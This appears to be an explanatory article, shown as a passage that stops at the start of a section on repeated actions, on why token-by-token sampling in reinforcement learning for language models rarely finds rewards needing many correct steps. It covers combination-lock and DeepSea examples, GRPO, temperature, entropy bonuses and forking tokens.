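# Exploration in sparse-reward reinforcement learning: why varying one token at a time rarely finds a reward that needs many correct steps

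## What makes exploration hard when the reward comes only at the end?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have long used it for game-playing programs and robots, and since 2022 they have also used it at scale on large language models that have already been pretrained to predict the next piece of text. Exploration means trying behaviour that the program does not yet favour. It is hard when the score comes only at the end of a long run of choices and almost every run scores zero.

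The textbook case is a combination lock. In the version in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a learner starts at one end of a chain of positions and has two actions at each. The good action moves it one position along, and the bad one ends the run. Only the good action at the last position gives a reward. If the chain has ten positions, a learner that goes wrong at the third scores zero, and so does one that goes wrong at the ninth, so the learner can't tell from its score that the second run came closer. Random guessing gets no reward until all ten guesses in a single run are right, and each added position makes that less likely. In a harder lock from *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), random play gets the best reward with probability $10^{-100}$. The same problem arises when a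 checker marks a proof only once it is finished, because nine good steps and one bad one score the same as ten bad ones.

Although undirected guessing fails on the lock, the 2023 monograph proves that a learner that directs its exploration can do well in a number of runs that grows only polynomially with the numbers of positions, actions and steps. One way to direct exploration is optimism, where the learner treats an action it has rarely tried as if it might yield a high reward, and so keeps returning to the edge of what it has explored.

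Researchers describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes. The state is the learner's situation, here its position on the chain. An action is one choice. The policy gives each possible action a probability in each state. An attempt is one complete run, also called an episode, a rollout or a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards over an attempt, sometimes with later rewards counted for less. A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, as in the lock, where only one action at one position earns a reward.

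### Text generation as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. This closely fits the same scheme, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

| Term | Combination lock | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | Position on the chain | The prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | One turn | The next token |
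| Transition | One position along, or the end | Appending the token to the text |
| Policy | The chance of each turn | The model's next-token distribution |
| Attempt | One run along the chain | One complete response |
| Reward | Paid at the last position only | Usually one score when the response ends |

When a language model writes a proof on its own, appending a token always has the same result, so all the randomness lies in the policy. A robot may reach a useful state because its foot slips, but the model can produce something new only by sampling from its own next-token probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, $\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$.

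Language models have far more states than the lock. Llama 3, an open language model that Yang and colleagues use as an example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. The training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens, and later twice that. Each distinct stretch of text is a separate state, so the number of states grows exponentially with length, and a guarantee that is polynomial in the number of states is of no practical use. Yang and colleagues describe language-model training as relying mostly on random sampling of tokens instead. This token-level exploration has two common controls.

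Temperature sets how random the sampling is. The model gives every token a raw score, and the sampler divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. If the only two possible tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 percent at temperature 1, the split is 75 to 25 at temperature 2 and about 99 to 1 at temperature 0.5.

Entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$ summed over the vocabulary, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the 90–10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits and the 75–25 split 0.81. Some training recipes add an entropy bonus to keep the policy from settling on one continuation too early, though Yang and colleagues point to strong results both with and without one.

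### How a score changes the policy

Most of these training methods are forms of the policy gradient. The trainer samples an attempt, works out which small change to the model's parameters would make that attempt more probable, and moves the parameters that way in proportion to the reward. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it for language models as

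$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the parameters, $R(x,y)$ is the reward for response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $J$ is the average reward over prompts and the responses that the current policy produces.

The logarithm in the formula turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the update has one term per token, and every term is multiplied by the same reward $R$. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed attempts contribute nothing, and the expected gradient equals the success probability times the average update from a successful attempt. When the success probability is one in a million, the expected gradient may not be zero, but a batch of a few hundred attempts will nearly always contain no successes, so the gradient estimated from it will be zero.

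In practice trainers subtract a baseline from the reward, so that an attempt counts as good or bad by comparison. Han and Hu show that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so long as the baseline does not depend on the attempt it is subtracted from, and the technique makes the estimate less noisy. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), obtains its baseline from a second network, typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same question and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the score

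$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This score is the advantage, and every token in the response gets the same one. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference model.

Suppose GRPO samples a group of sixteen responses, each with a reward of 1 or 0. If eight are correct, each correct one scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, it scores about +3.9 and the others about −0.26, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the group provides no learning signal. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge for methods that depend on the final outcome. Some later variants don't divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the scores, but an all-wrong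 group still provides no signal.

### Finding a reward is one problem, learning from it another

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a small game to distinguish exploration from credit assignment. An agent has to pick up a key, open a door with it and collect the reward inside. An agent that moves at random will rarely do all this, and only by luck. Exploration has to produce that successful run and more like it. Credit assignment begins once a successful run is in the data, when the training method has to determine that picking up the key mattered and a detour round the room did not.

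GRPO assigns credit crudely. If a response contains an arithmetic slip, then a correction, then the right answer, the slip gets the same positive score as the correction. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the more general point that policy gradients raise the probability of whatever came before a reward, regardless of its effect. Averaging over many attempts corrects for this, because a choice that helps appears more often in good attempts, while a choice that makes no difference appears about equally often in good and bad ones, so its updates cancel. But averaging only works with enough successes, so weak exploration also makes credit assignment worse.

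A trainer can restart a language model from any half-finished text. VinePPO uses this to score different parts of a response separately, by sampling fresh continuations from points along the response and checking how they turn out. But if no continuation succeeds, all these estimates are zero. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), which looks at credit assignment in language models, conjectures that finer-grained credit is more likely to be worthwhile on long tasks than on short ones. It also notes that current methods treat credit assignment and exploration as independent problems.

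Even if the data contains a correct attempt, the model may not soon produce another. According to the 2023 survey, many studies find that common methods, including PPO, struggle to extract a reliable signal from a few isolated successes, and that sampling those successes more often during training helps a great deal. The survey treats this as part of credit assignment, but the two are worth separating because replaying a success gives it more weight without improving how its individual steps are judged. The survey calls it "a fundamental open question" how high the success rate must be before a method starts to converge on a good policy.

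An experiment at Google shows that these difficulties can occur separately. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained sequence models to imitate agents that visit coloured places in a set order, in a grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot. They then gave the models longer routes in new orders, with a single reward for completing the whole route. Sampling one elementary action at a time, the pretrained models succeeded about once in a million attempts, and GRPO failed to learn within a million attempts. It failed for lack of exploration, since a million attempts at that rate contain only about one success.

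A restricted variant of the team's own method failed differently. It used a learned controller to steer the model's internal activations, but forced the controller to switch to a new setting at every time step. The authors report that this variant started with a high success rate, but it still did not learn. Training worked when one setting could last for many steps, and the authors attribute the difference to credit assignment. That explanation is reasonable but not certain, because they imposed the restriction while building the controller as well as during reinforcement learning, so the two controllers may differ in other ways.

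### The claim and its condition

Kobayashi and colleagues argue that because sequence models produce one token at a time, all their exploration during reinforcement learning comes from variation between tokens, which can be too little when the reward requires many correct tokens first. The claim is that token-level exploration stalls when the base model, the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts, almost never completes the required sequence. They favour exploring by choosing among multi-step actions, an old idea in the field.

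Sampling one token at a time can find a reward that needs many correct steps if the model already succeeds fairly often, and *DeepSeek-R1* provides the clearest evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with GRPO on ordinary token sampling, with sixteen attempts per question at temperature 1. Fixed rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, while responses grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens. At the initial rate, a model would average two or three successes in sixteen attempts. The AIME was a test and not the training set, and the average can include questions that the model never solved, but the initial success rate was still far above one in a million.

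The lock is also an imperfect analogy because a language model chooses each token based on all the earlier ones, whereas someone guessing at the lock picks each turn independently. A single early word, such as one that commits a proof to induction, can change the next thousand tokens. Sampling token by token can therefore produce a different approach as well as different wording, if pretraining has made that approach likely enough to be sampled. How often this happens is disputed. Yang and colleagues warn that a model can generate many variations of the same high-level strategy. Kobayashi and colleagues saw something similar in their failed runs, where the models reproduced action sequences from their training data and did not combine the subgoals in new ways.

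The difficulty depends on the model as much as on the task. The 2023 survey distinguishes delayed rewards, which depend on the learner's choices but arrive late, from sparse rewards, which are the same for almost everything the learner does. A mark at the end of a proof is always delayed. It is hardly sparse for a model that proves the theorem one time in five, but extremely sparse for one that succeeds once in a million attempts.

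## How fast does the chance of a reward fall as more correct steps are needed?

A task doesn't have to be long for its success rate to drop to one in a million. Suppose a learner picks uniformly among $k$ actions at each of $N$ steps, and only one sequence earns the reward. Each pick is right with probability $1/k$, independently of the others, so

$$P(\text{success}) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\right)^{N} = k^{-N}.$$

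The average number of attempts needed for a first success is the reciprocal of the chance of success, or $k^N$. With four actions and ten steps, the average is $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$. A learner that makes that many attempts still has a 37 percent chance of finding no reward, and it needs about 3.1 million attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Adding an eleventh step multiplies all these attempt counts by four.

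The combination lock is the $k = 2$ case of this calculation. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, any learner that does not adapt its exploration to what it has seen needs on the order of $2^H$ attempts for a lock with $H$ positions. A ten-action version in *PC-PG* (2020) also gives a small penalty for each correct step and none for a fatal one, so a learner that follows its early rewards will drift away from the correct sequence and do worse than uniform guessing.

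The same decay occurs in an open grid with no lock. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020) point out in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* that an agent's chance of moving consistently in any one direction decays exponentially with the number of random steps. Even when every move is random, the agent takes a very long time to reach the far corners.

### What directed exploration does differently

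In *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) built a problem, now usually called DeepSea, to separate good exploration from bad. A boat starts at the top left of a grid with $N$ rows and $N$ columns. Each move takes it down one row and one column to the left or right, so it reaches the chest at the bottom right only by going right every time. There are two actions, and which one moves the boat right varies from cell to cell. The chest holds either treasure, with a reward of $1$, or a bomb, with a reward of $-1$, with equal probability. Each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$.

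Random button-pressing reaches the chest with probability $2^{-N}$. For $N = 50$ that means about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ attempts on average (the paper's "over a quintillion" is a slip for a quadrillion). Osband and colleagues compare several strategies:

| Strategy | Attempts needed to learn |
|---|---|
| Take the action that looks best so far | Never learns |
| Explore only for immediate information | Never learns |
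| Take the best-looking action with random deviations | On the order of $2^N$ |
| Assume treasure until proved wrong | At most $N$ |
| Before each attempt, act on a random guess that fits the data | About $2N$ |

The learner that assumes there is treasure moves right in every cell where it has learned which button does so. It soon reaches a cell where it hasn't, presses a button, and learns that cell's buttons whichever way the boat moves. Each attempt therefore teaches it the buttons in at least one more cell on the route. The learner that explores only for immediate information fails because, once it has learned the buttons in the first cell, moving right incurs a penalty and the move itself teaches it nothing new.

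With directed exploration, the number of attempts needed therefore grows with the sum of the choices at each position rather than their product. In a lock with four actions and ten positions, a learner that remembers which actions have failed at each position makes at most three mistakes per position. It opens the lock within 31 attempts, while uniform guessing takes about a million on average. The general algorithms achieve something similar by adding a bonus to the estimated value of each action, which shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the learner has tried it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* gives a polynomial guarantee for one such algorithm, which loses at most roughly $HS\sqrt{AT}$ in total reward over $T$ attempts, with $S$ states and $A$ actions. Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped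 DQN*, combined directed exploration with neural networks and reported exponentially faster learning than random deviations allow.

The saving depends on information that the reward does not provide. In the lock, a bad action ends the run at once, so if the run is still going, all the earlier actions were correct. After a bad step in a proof, the model can usually write another thousand tokens, and the text so far may contain no sign that the step was bad.

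### From guessing to a trained policy

Suppose a pretrained model, which samples non-uniformly, gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all $N$ steps right is then $p^N$. At 99 percent per step, that is about 37 percent over 100 steps and 0.004 percent over 1,000.

| Chance of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 in 1,048,576 | about $10^{-60}$ | about $10^{-602}$ |
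| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | about $10^{-46}$ |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In the lower rows, cutting the error rate tenfold allows a task about ten times as long. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) explains this by noting that, with an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, $(1-\varepsilon)^N$ is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$, so the relevant quantity is the expected number of errors, $\varepsilon N$.

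*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level $s$ as $\ln s / \ln p$, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right. For a policy that is right 99 percent of the time, the rate falls to one half at 69 steps, but reinforcement learning can work with a much lower rate. The same policy still averages one success per group of sixteen attempts at 276 steps, and its success rate falls to one in a million only at about 1,375. A policy that guesses uniformly among four options at each step falls to about one in a million after ten steps.

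### Rare required decisions

A few uncertain tokens can lower the chance of a reward more than length does. These figures don't show this because they give every step the same probability, whereas a language model is nearly certain of most tokens and quite uncertain of a few. A thousand tokens at 99.99 percent each leave a 90 percent chance of getting all of them right, while three decisions at 1 percent each leave one chance in a million. A single 1 percent decision lowers the success probability by the same factor as 46,000 tokens at 99.99 percent.

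A *rare required decision* is a point that every successful attempt has to get past, and at which the current policy gives a low probability, say a few percent or less, to all the options that would work. The definition covers all the options together because a model can announce a proof by induction in many different words. If a task has $m$ such decisions, with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$ of getting each one right once the earlier ones are right, then

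$$P(\text{success}) = Q \times q_1 q_2 \cdots q_m,$$

where $Q$ is the chance that everything else goes right as well. A long calculation may contain no rare required decisions, and a three-line proof may contain two. Since the definition refers to the current policy, a decision can also stop being rare as training proceeds.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, similarly separate a small set of key tokens from the rest, give each group its own error rate, and argue that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text. They cite a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens depend noticeably on distant context, but these aren't necessarily the tokens that decide the answer. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their formula on a single benchmark. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a later paper in the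 same series, re-examines the best-known cases of steep decline and finds that accuracy is more closely related to features such as the number of facts to combine than to the number of tokens.

*Sparse but Critical* (Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a few choices can decide an answer. The team had a base model write solutions to AIME problems, but substituted the token chosen by a version trained with reinforcement learning wherever the two models' next-token probabilities differed markedly. On the 2024 AIME, changing about 38 tokens per response, under 4 percent of the text, raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, the trained version's level. Matching a more strongly trained version took about 280 changed tokens and raised accuracy to over 44 percent.

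But few of those tokens were rare required decisions. Accuracy rose gradually as the team allowed more replacements, which would be unlikely if every success required the same two or three choices. The trained models' preferred tokens at these positions were also among the base model's top three more than 80 percent of the time. A third-ranked token can still be improbable, but the base model already solved 8 percent of attempts, far more than it would if success required three choices that each had a 1 percent chance. The experiment supports the claim that length is a poor guide to difficulty, but it provides less evidence about tasks on which the base model almost never succeeds.

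### Several correct sequences

The formula $k^{-N}$ assumes that only one sequence is correct. If $M$ sequences are correct, uniform guessing succeeds with probability $M k^{-N}$. A fixed number of alternatives raises the chance by a fixed factor, so a second solution to the ten-step task only halves the expected number of attempts, to 524,288. Alternatives at every step help much more. If two of the four actions are acceptable at each step, there are 1,024 correct sequences and the chance rises to $(2/4)^{10}$, or one in 1,024. The chance still falls exponentially as steps are added, but much more slowly.

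For a language model, alternative solutions matter when they avoid a decision that the model rarely makes. Having a thousand ways to word the same unlikely idea helps only as much as it raises the idea's total probability. If a second method of proof works without that idea, and the model tries it 30 percent of the time, then the unlikely idea was never required.

### Errors that the learner can repair

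If a wrong turn of the lock left the learner where it was, random turning would advance one position every $k$ turns on average and open the ten-position, four-action lock in about 40 turns. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) identifies structural properties of decision problems that put an upper bound on the experience a learner needs when exploring purely at random. The exponential result applies to tasks that punish mistakes heavily, not to all random exploration.

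Text is often forgiving, because a model can notice a slip and correct it. If a policy makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and fully repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, the chance of success becomes

$$P(\text{success}) = \big(1 - \varepsilon(1-r)\big)^{N}.$$

If an agent makes an error on 1 percent of steps and repairs 90 percent of those errors, one step in a thousand leaves an unrepaired error. Its chance of success over 1,000 steps is then about 37 percent, compared with 0.004 percent without repair.

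Whether 90 percent is realistic depends on the kind of error. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) gave reasoning models a wrong first step as if it were their own. Most lost only 3.7 to 11.4 percent in accuracy, so they must have recovered from many of those errors, though they used more tokens to do so. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that models trained to reason at length recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary models on some tasks, but less often on a test of logical reading.

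Silent errors are much harder to correct. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted twelve models just after an agent had made a mistake that produced no error message, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. Without help, the best model, GPT-6.1-sol, corrected 21 percent of these errors and finished the task properly in 16 percent of all cases. With specific guidance on the repair, it finished properly in 27 percent. The benchmark contains only errors that still needed fixing, including some that nobody could fix, so these figures probably understate how often models repair ordinary slips. If $r$ were 21 percent, the 1,000-step task would succeed only 0.036 percent of the time.

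Also, perhaps few failed solutions can be repaired without starting over. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 1,068 failed solutions and estimated that at most 16 percent had a correct beginning followed by an identifiable error. Repairing the rest meant attempting the whole problem again. Retrying with a diagnosis of the error rescued 18.5 percent of the failures, compared with 15.1 percent without one.

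Repair helps less with a rare required decision than with a slip, because a model that slips can usually produce the right step, while a rare decision requires an option that the model hardly ever produces. The model can still improve its chances by trying several options within one attempt. If it picks the right option 1 percent of the time, ten independent tries include that option 9.6 percent of the time. For three such decisions, ten tries at each raise the chance of finding all three right options from one in a million to about one in 1,100. This works only if the model can recognise the right option.

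### Errors that come together

Multiplying per-step accuracies is valid only if errors are independent. If each of 100 steps is wrong in 1 percent of attempts and the errors are independent, the policy succeeds 37 percent of the time. With the same error rate per step, it would succeed 99 percent of the time if all the errors fell in the same attempts, and never if every attempt contained exactly one error.

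In training, the most important source of correlation is probably that some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 99.9 percent of steps right on half its questions and 98.1 percent on the other half, for an average of 99 percent. Over 1,000 steps, it succeeds on 18 percent of attempts overall, thousands of times more than the 0.004 percent it would reach if its accuracy were 99 percent on every question. Nearly all of those successes are on the easier half, because on the harder half it succeeds only about five times in a billion attempts.

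Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the less accurate the next answers were, except in models trained to think before answering. If a reward requires every step to be right, further errors make no difference, because the first has already ruled out the reward. The effect matters when a model can still repair its mistakes, because earlier errors make recovery less likely.

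Voting can remove independent errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle into its 1,048,575 moves and made a separate model call for each vote on a move. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other, and completed the puzzle without an error. Wrong votes were far more common on some steps than they would be if errors were independent, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. The team reduced these correlated errors by discarding overlong or badly formatted responses.

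If only one wrong answer competes with the right one, and each vote is right with probability $p$, voting until one answer leads by three votes selects the right one with probability $p^3 / \big(p^3 + (1-p)^3\big)$. At 99 percent per vote, this gives about one error in a million steps. Meyerson's team had put the strategy for the puzzle in every prompt, so the right move was nearly always the most likely answer. When a required decision is rare, with a 1 percent chance per vote, voting selects it only about one time in a million.

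## Why does more randomness in each token not help?

Raising the temperature makes sampling more random, so a model becomes more likely to make a choice that the reward requires but that it almost never makes. But the sampler draws fresh noise at every token, so the model also becomes more likely to make a mistake at every token it used to get right.

Suppose a solution contains three rare required decisions, with the right option at 1 percent each, and a few hundred routine tokens that are right 99.9 percent of the time. Each token is a choice between one right and one wrong option, and any slip is fatal. A temperature of $\tau$ then turns a probability $p$ into

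$$\frac{p^{1/\tau}}{p^{1/\tau} + (1-p)^{1/\tau}}.$$

| Temperature | Each rare choice | Each routine token | Successes per million, 200 routine tokens | Successes per million, 400 routine tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99.9% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 1.3 | 2.8% | 99.5% | 8.5 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 99.0% | 12 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 9.1% | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.003 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes getting all three decisions right about 760 times as likely, however long the solution is. But it also lowers the chance of success by about 3 percent for each routine token, so about 220 routine tokens cancel the gain. Overall, success becomes roughly twice as likely with 200 routine tokens and more than 200 times less likely with 400.

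A smaller increase in temperature works better, but even the best temperature gives only about 12 successes per million attempts for the shorter solution and 3 for the longer one. If a solution has more than about 2,000 routine tokens, any temperature above 1 lowers the chance of success.

Real sampling differs from the example in two ways, which have opposite effects. First, a vocabulary has many wrong tokens, and a high temperature raises their combined probability. If the 0.1 percent chance of a slip were spread evenly over a thousand tokens, temperature 2 would cut the probability of the correct routine token to about 50 percent, not 96.9 percent. Second, models repair some slips. If they repaired 90 percent of them, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise the chance of success with 400 routine tokens from about 1 in a million to over 200 in a million. But the repairs are sampled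 at the same temperature as the slips, so a repair rate measured at temperature 1 may not hold at temperature 2.

Experiments suggest that only a narrow range of temperatures is useful. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO at temperatures from 1.0 to 1.7, and average performance fell once the temperature passed 1.5. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, note that temperature can't change how the model ranks its options. If it ranks the wrong method above the right one, it does so at any temperature.

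### Entropy bonuses and entropy collapse

Temperature changes how the model samples, while an entropy bonus changes training by adding a multiple of the policy's entropy to the objective. The bonus is meant to prevent entropy collapse, in which the attempts in a group become nearly identical early in training. Yang and colleagues write that its weight is hard to set, because too small a bonus doesn't prevent the collapse and too large a one makes the output excessively random.

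The collapse follows from how updates change the next-token probabilities. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, give the approximate change in entropy at one position as

$$\Delta h \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big),$$

where $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in the raw score of token $v$. Entropy falls when training raises the scores of tokens that are already likely, or lowers those of tokens that are already unlikely. In their experiments the formula predicted the direction of change between successive checkpoints 95.5 percent of the time, leaving out a run that had broken down.

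A small share of tokens accounts for most of the fall in entropy, so some methods act only on those. Clip-Cov removes the updates for a few tokens where probability and advantage rise together most strongly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists one setting for the ratio as 0.0002, or two tokens in ten thousand. KL-Cov, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes it, keeps the updates for those tokens but penalizes changes there. The same paper tests an adaptive bonus that keeps entropy above a floor, which in one case is the model's entropy before training.

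Another control is the limit that PPO and GRPO place on each update. In a common setting, they give no further credit for raising a token's probability once it has grown by 20 percent. A token at 90 percent can't grow that much, so the limit never affects it, but the limit stops a token at 1 percent from going past 1.2 percent in a round of updates. "Clip-higher" raises the limit, for example to 28 percent. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions and with random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the matching limit on decreases raises it. Its experiments on mathematics show that adjusting the two limits can prevent the collapse. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that this has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because the limits then never apply.

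Keeping entropy high does not ensure that a model finds rewards. Yu and colleagues trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters with six methods, using the same 8,000 problems and eight attempts per problem. Entropy was clearly a poor guide to accuracy, and the methods ranked differently on the two measures. One method, GTPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 61 and 71 percent on MATH500, a set of competition problems. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov had the best average over five benchmarks and one of the lowest final entropies. Each run used a single random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

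The same team found that tokens in failed attempts had higher average entropy than tokens in successful ones for all twelve trained models. The difference mostly remained when the team compared attempts at the same questions, and it was statistically clear for ten of the twelve models. This suggests that it did not arise only because hard questions make a model both less certain and less accurate.

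Their decomposition of entropy explains why this matters for rare rewards. If $p_+$ is the success probability and $R$ records success or failure, the entropy of a complete response is

$$H(Y) = H(R) + p_+\,H(Y \mid R=1) + (1-p_+)\,H(Y \mid R=0).$$

If the probability of success is one in a million, variety among successful responses has a weight of one millionth in the total entropy, and nearly all the entropy comes from variety among failures. A bonus on total entropy therefore mostly rewards the model for producing more varied failures.

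Venkatkrishna and colleagues saw something similar in training. For each method, they counted the questions on which it produced at least one correct attempt and plain GRPO produced none, then subtracted the questions on which the reverse was true. Neither an entropy bonus nor a rule that raised the temperature when entropy fell had a positive net count. The entropy bonus produced well-formed attempts that were mostly wrong. The higher temperature produced more attempts with no answer, often because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

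### Raising randomness only at the forks

In the worked example, raising only the three decisions to temperature 2 and leaving the routine tokens at temperature 1 would produce a success about once in 2,000 attempts, even with 400 routine tokens. To do this, the sampler would need some way to identify the decisions.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the entropy at each of over a million tokens in an 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning on AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672. (With natural logarithms, an even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693.) The most uncertain tokens were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "since", which start a new step or change direction, while the most certain ones finished a word or a formula. The team called the most uncertain fifth "forking tokens".

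They then set separate temperatures for the two groups. Raising the temperature at the forks gave much better results than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. Lowering it at the forks hurt results more than lowering it elsewhere. The worked example predicts this pattern.

For training, they started from DAPO but kept only the updates for the fifth of tokens where the model was most uncertain. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that uses clip-higher and skips questions on which all attempts score the same.

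| Base model | 2024 AIME, all tokens | 2024 AIME, forking tokens | 2025 AIME, all tokens | 2025 AIME, forking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 33.3% | 34.6% | 25.4% | 26.3% |
| 14 billion | 45.2% | 50.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| 32 billion | 55.8% | 63.5% | 45.6% | 56.7% |

Training on only the other four fifths of tokens sharply reduced performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that nearly all the gains come from forking tokens, and that a uniform entropy bonus works poorly because it also adds randomness to tokens that should stay certain. Later methods use the same idea, for instance by branching an attempt at its most uncertain tokens or giving planning tokens extra credit.

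After training, more than 86 percent of the forks, the positions where the model is most uncertain, were the same as in the base model. When the team tried a Llama model that solved only about 1 percent of the training problems and often repeated words, they first had to train it on 10,000 correct answers from a stronger model.

Forking tokens also don't always coincide with rare required decisions. If a model gives the right option 1 percent and a single wrong option 99 percent, the entropy is only 0.056, far below Wang and colleagues' threshold, so the sampler would treat that decision as routine. If the other 99 percent is spread evenly over ten wrong options, the entropy is about 2.3 and the sampler would identify the fork, but temperature 2 would raise the right option only to about 3 percent. Selecting tokens by high entropy misses the places where the model puts nearly all its probability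 on one wrong option, and those may include the rarest required decisions.

### More randomness early, or longer attempts

Another way to protect routine tokens is to start the response at a high temperature and gradually lower it. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) observes that a model's entropy tends to shrink as its response goes on, and that branching early gives better majority-vote accuracy on a test of general knowledge than branching late. Yang proposes a temperature schedule that falls from 1.2 to 0.1 in one illustration, and reports that it improves training with several algorithms.

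The timing of the extra randomness can make a large difference. If all three decisions in the worked example come within the first 50 of the 400 routine tokens, a temperature of 2 up to that point and 1 afterwards gives a success about once in 8,800 attempts. But cooling can make a late decision harder to get right. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of picking a 1 percent option falls to about 1 in 9,800. An annealed schedule therefore helps when the first idea is the hard part, and hurts when the hard step comes after a long calculation.

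A different approach is to lengthen the attempt, so that the model can try several ideas before it answers. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* that ordinary sampling rarely produces long attempts. By their lemma, the probability of a response of length $L$ is below $(1-\varepsilon)^{L-1}$ for some constant $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so very long responses are exponentially rare. They call this the shallow exploration trap.

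The lemma assumes that the model has at least a chance $\varepsilon$ of stopping after every token, and its bound is weak when $\varepsilon$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, at most 37 percent of responses reach 1,000 tokens. If it is one in a million, the bound allows 99 percent to reach 10,000 tokens. A model rarely stops in the middle of a sentence, so $\varepsilon$ could be tiny. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses also grew to thousands of tokens with no reward for length.

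As a remedy, the team penalizes only wrong responses, for each token they fall short of a target length set somewhat above that of the starting model's response to the same question. A second penalty discourages repeated phrases, because the model could otherwise reach the target by repeating itself. Even under ordinary training, the share of distinct phrases fell as responses grew longer. With both penalties, average performance rose by 4.4 percent on tasks like those in training and 2.7 percent on others.

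These gains fit the idea that several tries within one attempt help when a model can recognise the right option. The length penalty also varies between wrong responses, so a group of failures can still produce an update. That update trains the model to write more but gives it no information about which idea to try.

### Repeating an action

All these refinements change how much noise the sampler adds and where, but they still draw the noise independently for each token. Noise can instead persist from one step to the next.

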